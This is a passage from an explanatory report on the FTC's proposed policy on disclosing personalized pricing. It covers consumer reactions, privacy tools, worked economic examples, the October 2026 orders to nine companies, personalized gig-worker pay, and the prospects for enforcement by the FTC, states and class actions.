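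That conclusion does not follow. If people rate how likely they are to buy on a scale from 1 to 7 and the average falls from 4 to 3, everyone may have become slightly less interested, so the result does not show how many would refuse an actual discount. The experiments were also about advertisements, and people may be more forgiving of a company that offers them money off. The FTC's example of a good notice concerns purchases from the same retailer, not browsing at another site. But Wagener has a point that an estimate of willingness to pay is an inference, and his sources suggest that people dislike learning about such inferences.

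Even a fall in actual sales would not show whether notices harm consumers. Suppose that 1,000 customers like Ana see a price of $4.50, 1,000 like Ben see $3.50, and a quarter of each group leave after reading the notice. The 250 from Ana's group buy the same milk elsewhere for $4.20, so together they save $75. The 250 from Ben's group go without milk that each valued at $3.80, so together they lose $75. Sales fall by 25% in both groups, even though the notice helped Ana's group and harmed Ben's. If the notice also included the average price, more of Ben's group might stay.

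Sellers may react more strongly than shoppers do. The FTC quotes a 2004 paper by Lan Xia and colleagues, which proposes that buyers who feel a price is unfair may complain, ask for a refund, tell other people or leave. The paper offers a framework for these reactions and does not measure how common they are. But ZipRecruiter's price cap and Instacart's retreat suggest that some sellers might drop personalized pricing rather than announce it. Ana would then benefit without doing anything, while Ben would lose out.

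Opinion polls also suggest that many people dislike the practice. Hepner (2026) told a Senate committee that support for new laws to curb surveillance pricing was at or near 78% among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The American Prospect reports another poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans called the practice unfair and the same number supported a ban on using customer data to set prices. Both polls came from organizations that campaign on the issue. They support the FTC's argument that personalization is material to shoppers, but a person who supports a ban may still accept a personalized coupon.

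New York could provide better evidence, because sellers there have had to display a notice since November 2025. Researchers could compare orders from New York with orders from neighboring states before and after that date. They would also need to know whether the customers who stopped buying had seen a higher or a lower price than other people. The FTC cites no data from New York in its proposal, and the state's short notice might affect shoppers differently from the fuller one the agency wants.

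### Private browsing, a VPN or another store

Whether the FTC's suggestions of private browsing and a virtual private network (VPN) would work depends on where the seller's data come from.

A private browser window starts without the cookies from earlier visits and deletes new ones when the shopper closes it, so a store cannot use those cookies to recognize a returning visitor. A VPN sends the shopper's traffic through another computer, so the store sees that computer's internet address instead of the shopper's. This can hide the shopper's city. Truth in Advertising cites a journalist who found hotel booking sites charging San Francisco residents as much as $500 a night more than travelers from other places. If the sites judged location by internet address, those residents could have seen a lower price by using a VPN.

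Neither of the FTC's two technical remedies works once a customer like Ana logs in, because the chain can then identify her from her account and look up everything she has bought through it. The FTC's example of an adequate notice describes this kind of price, so the remedies would not help the customer in that example unless she also logged out.

The tools would help in only a few of the FTC's seven scenarios:

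| Scenario | Private browsing or a VPN | Other ways to avoid the price |
|---|---|---|
| Food delivery to someone who cannot easily go out | Little help, because the order needs an address | Another delivery service, if there is one |
| Milk for a family with several children | No help while the customer is logged in | Another grocery store |
| Hotel room for a funeral | May help if the hotel relied on browsing data | Another hotel |
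| Ride for a passenger with no rival apps | No help inside the app | Installing a rival app |
| Ride to a medical facility in an emergency | No help inside the app | Perhaps none in time |
| Security cameras for a recent crime victim | May help until the customer enters a name or address | Another retailer |
| Online purchase from the retailer's parking lot | A VPN may help, unless the phone shares its exact location | Checking the price from home |

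Hiding can also fail because the customers who hide tend to be those who would be charged more. Suppose Ana and others like her start browsing the chain's website without logging in, to escape the price of $4.50. Ben stays logged in because he would otherwise lose his discount. The chain soon notices that its anonymous visitors are willing to pay more than average, and raises their price to $4.50. The switch in the app has the same weakness, unless the chain has to ignore a customer's use of it when setting that customer's price.

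Going to another store avoids this problem but takes time. If Ana needs two minutes to find the same milk for 30 cents less, she saves the equivalent of $9 an hour. The riders in the Prague study would have paid $13.21 on average to avoid an hour of waiting. Comparing prices for a whole basket makes more sense, since she may save several dollars at once.

Notices would make it easier for shoppers to compare retailers. The FTC suggests that shoppers choose a retailer that charges everyone the same prices, but they currently have no way to recognize one. If sellers complied with the proposal, shoppers could look for a store that shows no notice.

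### How disclosure can raise profits

The absence of a notice could also benefit sellers, because it would make a promise of uniform prices more believable. In some cases, sellers could profit from this at their customers' expense.

Suppose a shop sells a bag of coffee each month and pays nothing to supply it. Half of its many customers would pay up to $10 a bag, and the other half up to $4. Without data, the shop charges $10 every month and sells only to the first half. Over June and July, it earns $20 from each pair of customers (one of each kind), and neither customer gets any surplus.

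Now suppose that the shop keeps purchase records, the law does not require a notice, and customers suspect that the shop will use the records. They expect to be charged $10 in July if they pay a high price in June, and $4 if they don't buy in June. A customer who values the coffee at $10 could therefore gain $6 by waiting. To keep such customers from waiting, the shop does best to charge everyone $4 in June. Since everyone then buys, the shop learns nothing about them and charges $10 in July. It earns $18 from each pair, and the customer with the higher value gains $6.

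The shop would earn more if it could promise to ignore its records, but customers have no reason to believe such a promise. Under a disclosure law, the shop could be sued for hiding personalization, so if it shows no notice, customers can trust that their purchases will not affect the price. The shop then charges $10 in both months and earns $20, and the customers lose their $6.

The result is different if customers suspect nothing:

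| Situation | June price | July price | Profit per pair | Consumer surplus per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure law, suspicious customers | $4 | $10 | $18 | $6 |
| No disclosure law, unsuspecting customers | $10 | $10 for those who bought in June, $4 for the rest | $24 | $0 |
| Disclosure law, no personalization | $10 | $10 | $20 | $0 |

The disclosure law raises the shop's profit by $2 if customers already suspected personalized pricing and lowers it by $4 if they did not. The FTC's proposal is about customers who reasonably believe that everyone sees the same price. If shoppers already suspected personalized pricing, a disclosure requirement would be more likely to backfire by raising the seller's profit, but the FTC would also find it harder to prove that a seller that didn't disclose it had deceived them.

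## October to December 2026: orders to nine companies and the prospects for enforcement

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices. They are the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue; the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft; the food and grocery delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart; and the retailers Walmart and Target. The Commission approved the orders 2–0, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026). The orders are part of a Section 6(b) study, and the FTC has not accused any of the nine of breaking the law.

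### What the companies must explain

The FTC wants to know whether people pay different prices for the same ticket, ride or delivery because of loyalty programs or an analysis of their personal data. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the agency's phrase for the software involved, "superintelligence algorithms." According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, a September executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, so the phrase probably does not limit the study to unusually advanced systems. Ride-hailing and delivery companies must also document the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind their prices and their workers' pay.

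Each company has 45 days to respond after receiving its order, so a company that received its order on 28 October has until 12 December. The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the orders. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the FTC has set no public timetable for its findings.

Ferguson had announced in an interview that orders were coming. The law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity and Cities Join States* (2026) reports that he named delivery, ride-hailing and air travel as the industries that worried him most. He also acknowledged that the FTC cannot enforce the law against airlines, although it can make them answer questions for a study. If Delta's answers showed that it had misled passengers about its fares, the Department of Transportation, which has power over deceptive airline practices,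 would have to bring the case.

Answers from nine large companies cannot show how common personalized pricing is across the economy. The FTC may have chosen nine because a federal paperwork law generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions.

### What sellers know that vendors did not

The vendors that the FTC questioned in 2024 could describe what their tools could do, while sellers such as Walmart or Uber can tell the agency whether they turned a feature on, how many customers saw a different price as a result, and how large the difference was. Orders to sellers also cover software a company runs itself, such as the price-testing tools Instacart acquired with Eversight.

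Sellers may know what personalization does to the average price. A company that tests a pricing model often keeps a random group of customers on the old prices for comparison. If that group paid $4 for milk while everyone else paid $4.12 on average, the FTC would have a direct measure of the effect.

In its October announcement, the FTC said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study. Smalley reports that Ferguson closed that study and said he would not release its full findings, although in January 2025 he had called for a final report based on facts. The public therefore cannot compare what vendors told the FTC with what sellers tell it now.

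The new findings may also be hard to publish in detail. The FTC usually combines companies' confidential answers before releasing them, but if it combined only the answers of the two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Lyft, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The FTC may have to combine figures from different industries or leave some out.

### What the companies say

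Delta, JetBlue and Instacart told Reuters that they do not personalize prices, and the other six companies did not respond, according to Bot Mutiny. Walmart and Target had already addressed the subject publicly. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) quotes several of the statements.

Delta said it has never used, is not testing and does not plan any fare product that "targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data." Its 2025 statement had said "prices" instead of "offers," a word that seems to cover private discounts too. JetBlue said that demand and seat availability determine its fares and that all customers have access to the same ones. Walmart's chief executive said in September that the company does not and will not use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices.

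Target made a narrower statement, that it does not use personal information to *raise* prices. This does not rule out using that information to choose who gets a discount. Instacart said that it does not use personal information to set prices and that retailers set the prices on its site, but it had acknowledged earlier that advertisers may use behavioral data for discounts. Because the FTC asked about loyalty programs as well as prices, the companies' answers could show how much personalization happens through discounts.

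### Personalized pay

Ferguson said that people deserve to know whether companies use personal data to find the highest price a customer will pay and the lowest pay a worker will accept. The second practice works much like the first in reverse. A delivery platform can estimate each driver's chance of accepting an offer, *A*(*w*), and choose the pay *w* that gives the largest expected profit, (*v* − *w*) × *A*(*w*), where *v* is what the delivery brings in. Suppose that *v* is $12 and that the platform makes these invented predictions for two drivers, Cara and Dan:

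| Pay offered | Chance that Cara accepts | Expected profit from Cara | Chance that Dan accepts | Expected profit from Dan | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | 80% | $4.80 | 20% | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| $7.50 | 90% | $4.05 | 50% | $2.25 | $6.30 |
| $9.00 | 95% | $2.85 | 90% | $2.70 | $5.55 |

If the platform must offer both drivers the same pay, it offers $7.50. If it can make different offers, it offers Cara $6 and Dan $9, and its expected profit rises from $6.30 to $7.50. Cara earns less than Dan for the same work because she has accepted low offers before, perhaps out of need. In practice, the platform can pass a refused delivery to another driver, which makes low offers even more attractive.

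The FTC mentions acceptance history and phone usage as data that companies may use in this way, but it has not said that any of them do. Instacart told the Associated Press that it pays its shoppers based on distance, the number of items and the expected shopping time.

The August proposal covers prices but not pay, though the FTC has used Section 5 to protect gig workers before. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million over allegations that it had used customers' tips to cover part of the pay it had promised its delivery drivers, and in 2024 Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million over claims that it had exaggerated what drivers could earn. Both cases were about what the companies had told drivers. A case over Cara's $6 would be harder if the platform had promised nothing, because drivers already expect offers to vary with the distance and the time of day. The FTC would need evidence that drivers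 believe others would get the same offer for the same trip.

### Where the proposal stands

By early December 2026 the FTC had not announced a final version of its policy statement or any change to the text. It is unclear whether the comment period closed on 25 September, the extended deadline in the FTC's notice, or on 21 November, the extended deadline Durbin reported in late October. The FTC has no deadline to finish the statement, and it can sue under Section 5 whether or not it does.

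There was also no public sign of an FTC case over personalized pricing. According to Wiley, Ferguson indicated in his interview that the agency had active investigations in this area. Such investigations are usually confidential, so the agency could bring a first case with little warning.

### What the FTC could win in a first case

If the FTC sued the grocery chain over Ana's $4.50 milk and won, it could obtain an order that bars the chain from hiding personalized prices and sets out the notice it must give. The order would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to disclose "the basis" of a price could have the same problem unless the FTC explained how detailed the notice should be.

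The chain might also have to delete its pricing model if it had built it with improperly obtained data. The photo app Everalbum agreed in a 2021 settlement with the FTC to delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures. For a company whose prices depend on its model, deleting the model could cost more than adding a notice.

The FTC would have a harder time getting Ana her money back. For decades the agency asked federal courts to order repayment when they issued injunctions under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not authorize such awards. The decision overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business.

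Under Section 5 alone, the FTC would have to take the slower route to refunds. It would first need an administrative order, and then a court case over whether the chain should have known its conduct was dishonest. The chain would point out that the FTC offered its milk scenario "for discussion purposes only" and cited no earlier case against an undisclosed personalized price. That defense would be weaker if the FTC finalized the statement and the chain continued the practice afterward.

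The chain would owe civil penalties only if it later broke the order, and these could reach $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. A fully litigated administrative order, unlike a settlement, would also expose other sellers to penalties once the FTC had sent them notice of the decision. The FTC therefore has a reason to litigate one case to the end, even though a settlement might get customers their refunds years earlier.

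In a footnote to the proposal, the FTC mentions two narrower legal requirements that avoid most of these limits: the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions, and the rule on misleading fees for event tickets and short-term lodging. The FTC can seek both refunds and penalties for a first violation of either. Hiding how it personalized the price of a delivery membership could therefore cost the chain far more than hiding how it personalized the price of milk. The FTC would first have to convince a court that the use of personal data was a material term of the membership. The fees rule fits less well, because two hotel guests can see different room rates without either being misled about a fee.

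| Who sues | Order to stop | Money for customers | Penalties for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, under Section 5 alone | Yes | Only after a final administrative order and a second case | No |
| FTC, under the subscription law or the fees rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the seller knew or should have known |
| State attorney general, under a general consumer law | Yes | Usually | Usually |
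| Customers, under a state consumer law | In many states | Yes, if they prove a loss | No, but some states allow minimum or triple damages |

### Proving that a price was personalized

The FTC would first need the chain's records of what each customer saw. James points out that a price difference alone is not enough, because sales, timing and costs can also cause one. Suppose 2,000 customers looked at milk from the same store on the same day, and the chain had labeled half of them as families. If 80% of the families saw $4.50 but only 20% of the others did, a random price test would be a very poor explanation. If each customer had an even chance of seeing either price, a gap of at least 10 percentage points between the groups would occur less than once in 100,000 tries, and the gap here is 60 points.

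The chain might answer that families tend to shop in the evening, when it charges everyone more. Investigators could check this by rerunning the pricing software on Ana's order at the same time of day but without the family label. If the price drops to $4, the label caused the increase. If it stays at $4.50, the software may be using her diaper purchases in place of the label, so investigators would have to change those too.

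This only works if the chain has kept the version of the model it used that day and the data it held about Ana. Companies that retrain their models frequently may not keep old versions. Investigators could also create test accounts with different shopping histories and compare the prices they see. That would not require the chain's cooperation, but building realistic histories could take months.

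Even after proving personalization, the FTC would still have to prove deception or unfairness. In a Consumer Reports survey cited by James, 72% of people who had used Instacart in the previous year said they did not want it to charge users different prices for any reason. The finding suggests that personalization is material to shoppers, but it does not establish what they assume when they see a price.

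### How much weight the statement would carry

Judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so the policy statement would help the FTC mainly if judges found it persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court considers how thoroughly an agency examined a question, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. The August proposal is vulnerable on each count. It contains no survey of what shoppers expect and does not address the narrow rule on silence that the FTC adopted in the tractor case. The agency could fix both problems in a final version. If it never issued one, a judge would have little reason to treat the proposal as the agency's settled view.

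The FTC's choice of forum may matter more than its policy statement. In federal court, a judge would decide for herself what shoppers believe about grocery prices. If the FTC heard the case in its own administrative process, an appeals court would have to accept the FTC's findings of fact as long as the evidence supported them. A finding about shoppers' expectations made after a trial with expert witnesses would carry much more weight than the same claim in a policy statement.

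### State attorneys general and class actions

State attorneys general can often get money that the FTC cannot, and the two sometimes sue together. Colorado joined the FTC's case against the apartment company Greystar, and Maryland joined the one against Lindsay Auto Group. In a joint case over personalized pricing, the state could ask for refunds and penalties under its own law.

Some state courts may also give the FTC's statement more weight than a federal court would. State law directs courts in Massachusetts and Connecticut to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, and courts in Florida to give them "great weight." Sellers would argue that a proposal is not yet an interpretation, so finalizing the statement could make more difference in these states than in the FTC's own cases.

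California's attorney general began asking companies about personalized pricing months before the FTC's proposal. According to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), the office sent letters in a January sweep asking businesses how they used personal information to set prices, what they disclosed and what experiments they had run. The question about experiments could cover random price tests, which the FTC's proposal largely leaves out.

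Cities are getting involved too. Seattle's council approved a ban on personalized grocery prices at chains with at least 20 locations worldwide, with exceptions for ordinary loyalty programs and group discounts. The ordinance was awaiting the mayor's signature in early October and would take effect in September 2027.

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so Ana cannot sue under it, but she could sue under her state's consumer law. Frankfurt Kurnit describes "a growing wave of class actions" over the use of consumer data to set prices. Her lawyers could quote the FTC's statement to support their reading of the law, and a chain that had given the full notice could quote it in its defense.

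The terms of many shopping apps require customers to bring disputes to arbitration one at a time, and the Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms since 2011. Few people would go to arbitration over a loss of $31 a year. If Ana's case did reach court as a class action, she would have to show that she and the other class members had paid too much, and it is unclear what price theirs should be compared with. Customers like Ben, who paid less because of their data, would not belong in the class, and her lawyers would need the chain's records to tell the two groups apart. Some states make small claims more worthwhile. New York's general consumer law, for example, lets a person who proves a loss of less than $50 recover $50.

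The FTC's study could help such plaintiffs even if the agency never sues anyone. The plaintiffs would not see the companies' confidential answers, but if the FTC published a finding that delivery apps use household data to set prices, their lawyers would know which records to demand.
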